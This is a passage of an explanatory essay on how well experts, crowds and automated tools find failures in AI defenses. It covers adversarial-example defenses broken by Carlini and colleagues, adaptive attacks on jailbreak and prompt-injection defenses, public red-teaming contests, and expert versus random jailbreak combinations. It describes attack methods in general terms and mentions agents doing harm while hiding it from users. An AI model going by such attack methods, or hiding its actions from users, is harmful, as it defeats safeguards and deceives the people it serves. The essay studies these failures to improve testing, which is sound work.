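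Most reports were poor, with an average grade of 0.68. People who rated themselves as experts scored about 0.7 points higher than those who rated themselves as novices. Participants' confidence in their reports did not predict the grade. Their level of education made no significant difference either, although the paper's summary says that specialised education helps. The experts also wrote much longer reports, and longer reports got higher grades, so part of their advantage may have come from thoroughness. Working out what an intruder has done is more like finding failures than rating risk, and experience can help more with it because the evidence is already in the logs.

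### Domain experts and generalists forecasting AI

People often have to answer questions about AI risk by forecasting, because they have no log or reference panel to consult. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament that compared experts in subjects such as AI and biological threats with superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions about world events. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by then.

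Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. The gap between the groups was similar for several standard tests of AI models. Across all the tournament's subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

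Knowing the field helped forecasters predict what AI would soon be able to do, but even the experts considered the actual outcome unlikely. The tournament's better-known questions, about catastrophes later in the century, are harder to learn from. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with how much long-term danger they expected, so we can't use the scores to decide whose view of that danger to trust.

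Red teamers could take part in a similar contest on questions closer to their work. Before an AI company releases a model, experienced attackers, machine-learning researchers and generalists could each estimate the chance that someone will publish a way around its safeguards within 30 days, or that criminals will be caught using it for a particular kind of fraud within a year. Attackers would probably do well on the first question, which depends on whether a failure exists and how hard people will look for it. The second also depends on what criminals want and what other tools they have, so a good score on the second, rather than the first, would support the claim that breaking systems improves judgment about risk. The contest would need dozens of questions, because someone could do well on three or four by luck.

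### What a failed attack proves

Much of the evidence about a system's safety consists of failed attacks. Suppose a company makes 3,000 attempts to get a model to do something forbidden, and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 0.1%, this is about 5%. A success rate above 0.1% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When every attempt fails, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

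Even if everything in that calculation is right, 0.1% may not be low enough. A model that receives a million such requests a day could fail up to a thousand times a day. Somebody who tries a thousand times, with a 0.1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers produce the 3,000 attempts by rewording 30 basic ideas, and rewording makes little difference, they have run only about 30 trials. The upper bound is then close to 10%.

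A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Pollsters can estimate the views of a whole country because they sample its people at random, but nobody can sample at random from all the attacks that anyone might invent. The 3,000 failures therefore put no limit on the chance that a new attacker with a new method will succeed. The bound is most useful for predicting what happens when ordinary users, or attackers much like the testers, keep doing what they have been doing.

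Skilled attackers don't work at random either. They learn from each failure and change their approach, so the formula doesn't describe their attempts. It is better to judge their failure by how likely they were to find a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose the company initially sees a 50% chance of such a flaw. If the tester would find it 80% of the time, a fruitless search lowers the chance to about 17%. If the tester would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

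Experience could improve the estimate in two ways. An experienced attacker is more likely to find a flaw, so their failure to find one is better evidence that the system is safe. They may also have a better idea of their own chances of finding one, like the Russian physicist who measured the sapphire crystals, though Holm's results are a reason not to assume this calibration. A tester who finds 20% of serious flaws but believes the figure is 80%, and who finds none in a system, will tell the company that the risk is 17% when it should be 44%.

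A company can estimate a tester's chance of finding a flaw by planting flaws in a test version of the system and counting how many the tester finds. This estimate is reasonable for flaws like the planted ones. But the tester's chance of finding a kind of flaw that neither the tester nor the company has thought of may be close to zero. If so, and the tester finds nothing, the company's estimate of the chance that such a flaw exists should stay near the 50% it started with.

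## Defenses against adversarial examples

How much a failed attack proves depends on who carried it out, and research on image-recognition models shows that people can misjudge this badly. For more than ten years, researchers have proposed defenses against attacks that fool these models and reported that their own attacks on the defenses failed. A small group of specialists then broke many of the same defenses. The specialists also published advice on testing, so we can see how other researchers tested their defenses once that advice was available.

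The most prolific of them is Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked at Google for years and later moved to Anthropic. He co-wrote all the main attack papers described below.

### Searching for the worst case

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading model had labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admitted that nobody has much to gain from this particular attack. Researchers study the problem because it is a very simple case of a model failing when somebody wants it to fail, one they still can't prevent.

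Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state the attacker's problem mathematically. A model f takes an image x whose correct label is y. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying close to the original:

maximize L(f(x′), y) over all x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε

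D measures the difference between two images, and ε is the largest difference the attacker may introduce. Researchers often let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Without a limit, the attacker could paint the whole picture grey. Papers usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one.

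Random testing is a poor way to find the worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker can do much better by using the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the loss (a measure of the model's error) fastest. Developers train a model by calculating how each of its internal settings affects the loss, then adjusting the settings to lower it. An attacker does the same calculation for an image's pixels and adjusts them to raise the loss. After each small step, the attacker undoes any change that exceeds the limit on altering the image, then recalculates the gradient. A thousand steps take a minute or two on a model of reasonable size.

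In principle, anyone who can train a model can also attack it with the same kind of calculation. This surprised Carlini, who came from computer security, where people have to find a program's bugs one by one because no such calculation reveals them.

As with other attacks, though, a search can fail either because there is no adversarial example to find or because it got stuck, and the reported accuracy is the same in both cases.

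### Three rounds of broken defenses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten methods that seven recent papers had proposed for detecting altered images. Many of the methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes unintentionally. Some added randomness, for instance, and others included a step with no usable gradient. Slightly altered images still fooled the models, but attackers could no longer find those images by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues estimated a usable gradient in other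 ways and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

The other two defenses were versions of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. With the better one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the model still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack. Madry's team had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommended for spotting a spoiled gradient, and had devised the standard version of the step-by-step attack described above. So people who build defenses can test them well, at least if they are also good at attacking.

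In February 2019, several of the attackers joined Madry and others in publishing the guidance that contains the formula above. The items on its checklist include stating exactly what the attacker may do and checking that the attack succeeds more often when larger changes are allowed. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that had already failed. They described the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and one of the first reads "Do not mindlessly follow this list". They meant the checklist as a memory aid and warned against using it to decide whether a test was good enough.

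Their most important advice was to use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for the particular defense. They wrote that after spending months building a defense, authors must switch their frame of mind and try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then selected thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke all of them. In most cases, the defended model was no more accurate under attack than a model without the defense. The team chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and dropped none because of the results, so the perfect record isn't due to reporting only the successes.

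### Why the advice was not enough

The thirteen defenses are an imperfect test of the 2019 guidance because eight of them date from 2018 or 2019, and some of their authors had probably finished before the guidance came out. But most authors had followed its main recommendation in some form, so the failures still need explaining.

One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The checklist recommends trying attacks that defeated similar defenses, so an author could follow it on that item and still make this mistake. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed attack can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a weak defense that stops that attack and little else.

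Other authors designed their own attacks but aimed them at the wrong target. The most instructive case is a defense whose authors "seemed to have done everything right", and which the researchers who broke it had first expected to survive. It used a classifier to label each picture and a separate detector for each possible label, which could reject the picture as suspicious. An attack only had to fool the classifier and the detector for the wrong label. The authors' attack also targeted the other detectors, which used up some of the small change it was allowed to make to the picture. A better-aimed attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

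The written advice covered this mistake only in general terms. The checklist's advice is to change the loss function "as appropriate", and deciding what is appropriate for an unfamiliar design takes judgment. The experts also first thought the defense was sound, which shows that an attacker's first impression can be wrong.

For another of the thirteen defenses, the authors had run the same attack with two loss functions, and it succeeded 8.5% of the time with one and over 32% with the other. Tramèr and colleagues knew from experience that the gap is normally a few percentage points at most, so they suspected an error. They read the code and found that the authors' version of the standard attack left out a step. This is recognition as Simon described it, and the cue was a gap that would look normal to someone who had run the attack only a few times.

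Once somebody has explained that cue, anyone can look for it. Tramèr and colleagues thought earlier attack papers had contributed to the bad tests by presenting only the final, successful attack, not how the attackers found it or what else they tried. The laser builders' papers had similar gaps. Much of the missing knowledge was what Collins calls relational, meaning that it could be written down, and Tramèr's team tried to do that. For each defense, they recorded their first suspicions, the experiments that failed and the attack that worked, and added exercises for the reader.

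They also explained why they stopped before reducing the accuracy of the classifier-and-detector defense to zero. They thought nobody would lower it much further, because the defense was simple, their attack was simple enough to rule out most mistakes, and running the attack for longer and from more starting points lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Others can check these reasons, but there is no proof that a better attack doesn't exist.

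### Part of the skill becomes software

While Tramèr's team was arguing that attacks need careful work by hand, Croce and Hein (2020) were automating them. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they combined four attacks into a program called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. The program counts the defense as beaten on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Because the attacks have different weaknesses, one often works where another fails.

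AutoAttack gave the field a common measure of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that used it to score more than 120 defended models. According to Carlini's talk, the best scores rose steadily before 2020, and he had hoped they might be near 90% by 2024, but they levelled off. Anyone could see the levelling off from the scores without asking a specialist to attack each model.

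AutoAttack is weaker against unusual designs. Croce and Hein tested it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team broke, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject suspicious images.

Later researchers automated more of the work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that takes techniques from experts' published attacks and searches for a combination that works on a new defense. The program was clearly stronger than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses and at least about as strong on the rest. Its creators claimed to have automated part of the process, but not necessarily all of it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that another group had developed warning signs that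 an evaluation has probably failed.

Creating tools such as AutoAttack took experience, but running them takes much less. A competent student can now use AutoAttack to do much of the testing of ordinary image defenses that once required a specialist. An expert is still useful for testing unusual defenses and for noticing when the software gives an absurd result.

### A break that took one character

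In his talk, Carlini gave an example of an absurd result that nobody acted on. He demonstrated a defense published at a top security conference that year, using the paper's own code. The model labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. Under the paper's attack, accuracy on the sample rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. Carlini reasoned that if stepping in one direction made the model more accurate, stepping in the opposite direction should make it less accurate. He changed one character in the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

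The talk doesn't name the defense, but it seems to be SABRE. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports the same break, with a final accuracy of 4%. It was Carlini's fourth attack on SABRE. Changing one line of the original test code had reduced SABRE's accuracy to zero, and SABRE's authors released new code after each break. The one-character change worked on the fourth release.

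It didn't take an expert's intuition to see that something was wrong with the SABRE paper. It reported about 93% accuracy even when an attacker was allowed to change any image enough to turn it solid grey, which would leave the model guessing. On a set of speech recordings, it reported higher accuracy under several attacks than under none. The 2019 checklist covers both warning signs. Carlini gave the checklist and a picture of the paper to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and it identified both problems, though he had told it which passages to look at.

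The authors replied that SABRE filters out noise, so accuracy might well rise under attack, and that a generative model shouldn't judge research papers. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks, and had left designing a new one for future work. They had also run AutoAttack, but a test program can't make up for a bug in the code around it. The conference's reviewers missed the problem too, although the knowledge needed to catch it had been public for five years.

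### Carlini's remembered list

In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said that when he looks at a new image defense, he goes through a long list of things he has broken before and asks which pattern it fits. Once he recognises the pattern, the rest is mostly engineering. Breaking the conference defense took him an hour or two.

When the host asked about his intuition later in the interview, Carlini said he first forms a rough idea of what ought to be true, then works out the details. He couldn't explain where the idea comes from, except to say that a defense "looks spiritually similar to this other thing that broke". He called this intuition "mostly an exercise in having practiced" and compared himself to mathematicians who find a proof quickly because they have spent twenty years studying similar ones.

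Image defenses meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition unusually well. When Carlini attacks a defense, one of his first two ideas usually works. If his best five or ten fail, he rarely finds another that works.

Carlini's record is less informative about how well he judges safety. He remarked that a predictor that always said a defense would fail would be almost as accurate as he is. Like Ana in the earlier example, such a predictor can't tell one case from another. Carlini thinks his advantage, if he has one, is in knowing why a defense fails. He also acknowledged that choosing what to attack raises his success rate. He mostly ignores variations on adversarial training because he expects them to hold up, and looks for defenses that seem odd.

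Carlini's intuition transferred to at least one related problem. Some researchers have tried to build language models that the public can download but can't retrain for harmful purposes. Carlini read one such proposal and assumed it would fail, because its arguments closely resembled those for image defenses that had failed years earlier. Students he advised showed that he was right, though they needed many new techniques. But Carlini said he didn't know yet how to think about people who talk a chatbot into misbehaving. He had expected mathematical attacks to be stronger than a person typing, and so far they weren't. In his talk, he said he could test an image defense in two days but didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He also warned alignment researchers that their field might repeat his field's mistakes.

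### The same mistake with language models

Developers of language models try to prevent both jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses against one or the other. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr's team achieved rates above 90% against most of the defenses. For one defense, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

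Many of the original authors had tested against a fixed collection of old attacks, or had run a general attack program without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. So a new group of researchers had not learned the written lesson, even though it was easy to find and applied directly to them.

The attackers had several general search programs. For each defense, they picked the program they judged most likely to beat it, then adjusted that program. They assumed that an attacker has plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defenses can be broken but don't show how little computing power would be enough. On a selected subset of tests, one program succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in an online contest, taken together, succeeded every time.

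Some newer papers are more careful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defense, first tests existing ones with both fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defense, reports that an adaptive attack program failed against it, but cautions that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Carlini and colleagues made much the same point in 2019.

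Defenses that don't depend on the model's own judgment may be more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 automated attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks. However, spotting a known secret is easier than recognising harmful advice, and all the attacks came from one automated system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a standard way to attack defenses that sit outside the model, to test whether the field is "repeating its mistake".

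Prompt injection remains unsolved for the strongest current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), AI attackers tried to trick a range of models. The most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts, but only 66% when it could make the maximum number. A developer who stopped testing at 150 attempts would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

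### Lack of knowledge or lack of incentive

The researchers who built these defenses may have known enough to break them but had too little reason to try. When Cognitive Revolution's host asked how much it matters to really want to know the answer, Carlini said that incentives were "maybe half" of why outsiders break defenses so much more easily than the people who built them. Someone who has spent six months on an idea wants it to work, and if they break it themselves, they have nothing to publish. Reviewers may make this worse, because a paper claiming near-perfect protection is more tempting to accept than one claiming a small improvement.

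Several facts support this explanation. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenses' developers had tried. The SABRE authors knew that an earlier attack had broken a similar defense, but did not adapt that attack to their own. Researchers who set out to show that a defense works may also resemble Braz's code reviewers, who missed most flaws until someone asked them to look for security problems.

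But incentives can't explain everything. The code for all thirteen defenses was either published or supplied on request, and it would be odd to share code you suspected wouldn't survive inspection. The classifier-and-detector paper includes what seems to be an earnest attempt to break its own defense. SABRE's reviewers had no stake in its success and still missed figures that could not be right, though a reviewer gains little by spending two days on someone else's code.

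Outsiders also have the advantage of going second, whatever their skill or motivation. The author has to anticipate every attack, while the attacker can study one finished defense for months and use whatever the field has learned since. An author who swapped places with the attacker might do much better.

If Carlini's estimate is roughly right, an AI company could get much of the benefit of expert attackers by having its systems tested by competent people who lose nothing when a system fails. Nasr and colleagues still advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defenses by hand, because a defense's designer is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

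Specialist attackers also have an incentive to report successes, because a paper describing several weeks of failure is much harder to publish than one describing a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues have published dozens of successful attacks, but nobody outside the group knows how many other defenses they examined without publishing an attack. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much to trust a defense on the grounds that they haven't broken it.

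## Crowds, security experts and domain experts testing language models

There are too few specialists like Carlini to attack every new language model, and a specialist in attacks may not recognise every kind of harm. AI companies therefore also recruit members of the public and professionals from other fields to make their models misbehave. Crowdworkers and volunteers need no particular skill. Attack experts have learned how to make a system fail, either in security jobs or by practising on language models. Domain experts, such as doctors or chemists, know the field the harm involves, even if they have never attacked a system.

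Organisers don't always record which kind of tester they used. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and software in the other 190. Of the 38, the review lists nine with domain experts, four with attack experts, two with crowdworkers and one with the general public. One exercise, on financial services, is listed under both kinds of expert, and more than half of the 38 aren't listed under any of the four groups. "Domain expert" is a loose label that covers clinicians, specialists in biological threats and people who tested models from a Spanish or Basque point of view.

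### Paid crowds and conference visitors

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models. Nearly all came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They tried to get a chatbot to say offensive or harmful things on any subject they liked. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, so the worker had two chances at a harmful reply. Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings about 35% of attempts succeeded.

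About 50 of these workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, successful or not. The researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness from an automated score of how harmful the chatbot's replies were, and some workers were much more effective than others. The data was collected anonymously, so nobody can say whether the best workers had experience of attacking software. Some of the most prolific workers may have been responding to the pay, which was between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations on Mechanical Turk. Workers could earn more by reusing one request with a word or two changed, and some did.

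The crowd also missed a successful type of attack that Anthropic's own staff found through informal testing. No crowdworker tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The staff may have found their attack because they knew the models well and had no quota to fill, rather than because they were more skilled at attacking.

In August 2023, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON attacked eight models from leading AI developers in a three-day public contest. The contest grew out of a partnership with the White House, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The contest was meant to be widely accessible, and visitors looked for single prompts that would produce an unwanted reply.

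These crowds tended to look for failures unlike the ones ordinary users complain about. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted samples of the Anthropic and DEF CON conversations by topic, along with 3,165 conversations that users of a commercial chatbot had flagged as undesirable. Of the flagged conversations, 954 were about advice or recommendations and 426 were about images or software. The larger Anthropic sample had 20 and 1 on those topics, and the DEF CON sample had 16 and 11. Anthropic's workers mostly tried to elicit content about crime, malicious help and sexually explicit stories, while many DEF CON visitors tried to extract passwords and personal data. Users' complaints don't measure danger, and the topics partly reflect what each group could do with its chatbot. Still, a large crowd with open instructions can leave whole topics almost untested.

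### Looking for a flaw at DEF CON in 2024

The next year's contest at DEF CON required more than a single bad reply. Everyone attacked the same model, which came with a model card, a document describing how the model should behave. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To win the larger prizes, entrants had to show that some kind of request made the model misbehave more often than the card implied. Human judges worked through the weekend to read every report.

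Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for the best single submission and described the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024). Shea-Blymyer began with a jailbreak, which earned a small bounty, then learned from an organiser that the real target was the model card, which did not mention legal advice. The model readily agreed with common misconceptions about the law, but Shea-Blymyer had to read each answer closely to check that it was wrong. Asking about laws that did not exist was much easier, because any summary of them had to be made up. The judges asked for 20 such examples, and the organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the card.

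Shea-Blymyer credited the win to understanding what the organisers meant by a flaw, knowing what language models tend to get wrong, and sensing which errors could hurt people. Only the second is much like the pattern recognition that hackers describe. This is one winner's explanation, though, and people who lost may have had the same strengths.

Shea-Blymyer concluded that testing a model's legal advice requires lawyers. No lawyer worked on the winning entry, but it didn't need legal knowledge because its questions had no right answer. Finding a subtly wrong reading of a real law, and knowing whether a client would lose a case over it, would still require that knowledge.

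### The prize competitions of 2025 and 2026

Public contests have since become larger and more regular. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with the main AI developers. The targets are agents, models that can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in the spring of 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built from 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

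A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), focused on prompt injection. It offered $40,000 over three weeks and attracted 464 people. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Entrants succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, whose own model is now a target, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a new three-week public bounty.

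These contests are very good at proving that failures exist, but less informative about who is good at finding them. Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on their results, much as happened with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Anyone could enter, but large prizes attract people who expect to win them, and Zou and colleagues even call their entrants "expert red-teamers" in one place. A result that looks like evidence for crowds may therefore be mostly the work of a few attack experts. To find out whether experience helped, the organisers would need to know each entrant's background and how many hours they spent.

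### One expert against random search

Fixing the number of attacks makes it easier to separate skill from effort. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this in the summer of 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They had collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and written software to combine them. The software generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer then chose another 500. The report usually refers to "experts", but one person made all 500 choices.

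The team tried both sets on four leading models, asking for help with five subjects: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear or radiological weapons, and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 attacks |
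|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experience helped a great deal on the two weaker models. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert relied on a few techniques that tend to work and left out several that don't help or are counterproductive.

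But the expert's attacks tended to work best on the same combinations of model and subject as the random ones. Timm and colleagues compared average success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects, and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the ten identically. They concluded that the expert had exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, without finding different ones. A developer who only wanted to know which subjects its model handled worst could have learned almost as much from the random attacks. For somebody who already had the software, finding one universal jailbreak at random cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

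The design of the experiment made this result likely. Both sets used the same 67 techniques and had to cover the 23 main ones evenly. The expert could not invent a technique or change an attack after seeing how a model replied. The comparison therefore measures one part of an attacker's skill, knowing which familiar techniques work well together. Much of that knowledge can be written down. Now that the team has measured how much each technique helps, a program could favour the best ones without an expert's advice.

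The random attacks also don't show what a novice could do, because people had found and adapted the techniques and removed nonsensical combinations before the software picked any. The attacks probably did better than a beginner starting from scratch would have, but worse than an expert free to choose any approach.

### Deciding whether a reply is harmful

People often disagree about whether a model's reply was bad, so the measured success rate of attacks depends a good deal on who rates them. After Anthropic's exercise, three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success on a five-point scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 when they compared the ratings of the reviewers and the original attackers. The highest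 value was 0.55, when they reduced the scale to yes or no and left the attackers out.

Careful instructions can improve agreement. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies as jailbroken or not, using instructions that listed what to look for, such as specific methods, quantities or steps. Two people labelled a fifth of the replies separately, and their agreement was 0.80 on a similar scale.

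But the labellers were not experts in weapons, and their instructions didn't require them to judge whether an answer was correct. For the most technical requests, a reply counted if it was specific enough for a subject expert to check. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess how accurate the replies were or how much they would help someone do harm. People who are good at attacking models can agree that an attack has succeeded without knowing whether the model's answer would work. Ganguli's team had the same difficulty when crowdworkers asked about bombs and drugs.

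FAR.AI used subject experts earlier, before any attacks took place. Two experts checked each of 180 technical requests, rating whether it made scientific sense, how harmful an answer would be and whether someone could make the request sound innocent. They mostly agreed about biology, nuclear and radiological threats and cyberattacks, but less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. Domain experts therefore contributed most to choosing which questions to ask. Their disagreement also helps in judging risk, because it identifies requests that a model can't simply refuse without turning away legitimate users.

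The STAR study tested whether personal experience of a harm makes a difference. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 people, who produced 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each tester received detailed instructions, including which rule to make the chatbot break and sometimes which race or gender to target. Members of the targeted group made about half of the attacks aimed at a race or gender. Two raters then judged each conversation. If their ratings differed widely, a third rater read their reasons and gave another opinion.

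Belonging to the targeted group made no significant difference to how often attackers succeeded. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. Group membership did affect ratings. Raters from the targeted group thought the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for other raters. (The article's text gives the second figure as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and to stereotypes that sounded like compliments. Outsiders were more likely to accept a reply because it came with a disclaimer.

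Stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since nobody had an independent measure of the harm. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is about are the most entitled to judge it. The study also sent medical conversations to medical professionals and questions of public interest to fact-checkers. Only these professionals rated them, so their ratings can't be compared with another group's.

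### Why the results are hard to compare

Clinicians have also red-teamed language models, and Feffer and colleagues' review includes two exercises that used them in different ways. Chang and colleagues, in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), held a live event where people with specialised qualifications worked individually on particular kinds of harm. Balazadeh and colleagues, in *Red teaming large language models for healthcare* (2025), put people into 12 groups of three to five and did not restrict what they looked for. If one event had found more failures than the other, the teamwork, the choice of harms or the clinicians themselves could have been the reason.

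Comparisons between kinds of tester have the same problem, usually in a worse form, because almost everything else differs as well.

| Exercise | Testers | Reward | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | Mostly a fee for every five conversations | The tester's own rating, or an automated score of harm |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 313 recruits | Payment for time | Raters thought the chatbot had broken a rule |
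| DEF CON 2024 | Conference visitors | Bounties | Judges accepted a report of a flaw |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 entrants | Prizes for the most and the fastest successes | An agent broke its rules, according to an automated judge, with appeals to human experts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 entrants | Prizes | Usually, an agent did harm and hid it |
| Timm and colleagues | One red teamer and a random generator | None reported | An attack worked on 75% of requests in a subject |

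Pay affects what people look for. A fee for each conversation encourages quick, repetitive attempts, while a prize for being first encourages people to try something new. Time varies from about half an hour to two weeks in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Access varies too. In Dziemian's contest, attackers could read the agent's whole conversation with its user before planting their text, which a real attacker could rarely do. The expert at FAR.AI, by contrast, had to decide on every attack in advance.

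Results can differ severalfold depending on how success is defined, even within one contest. Dziemian's entrants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Zou's 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper's success rate, calculated per session, averages 12.7%. The count also depends on whether each tester gets a separate score or all share one, as the crowd did in Nasr's contest.

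Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter when nothing else changes. They started with the instructions that five organisations had given to human testers, including Anthropic's crowdworkers and the entrants in the 2025 prize contest. A language model rewrote these for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same model followed each version to make 100 attacks on each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. Of the replies, 20,812 were usable.

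Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Medium-length instructions had a success rate of 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. Of the three levels of detail, naming a harm only in broad terms gave the highest rate, partly because some models refused as soon as an attack mentioned a specific weapon. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

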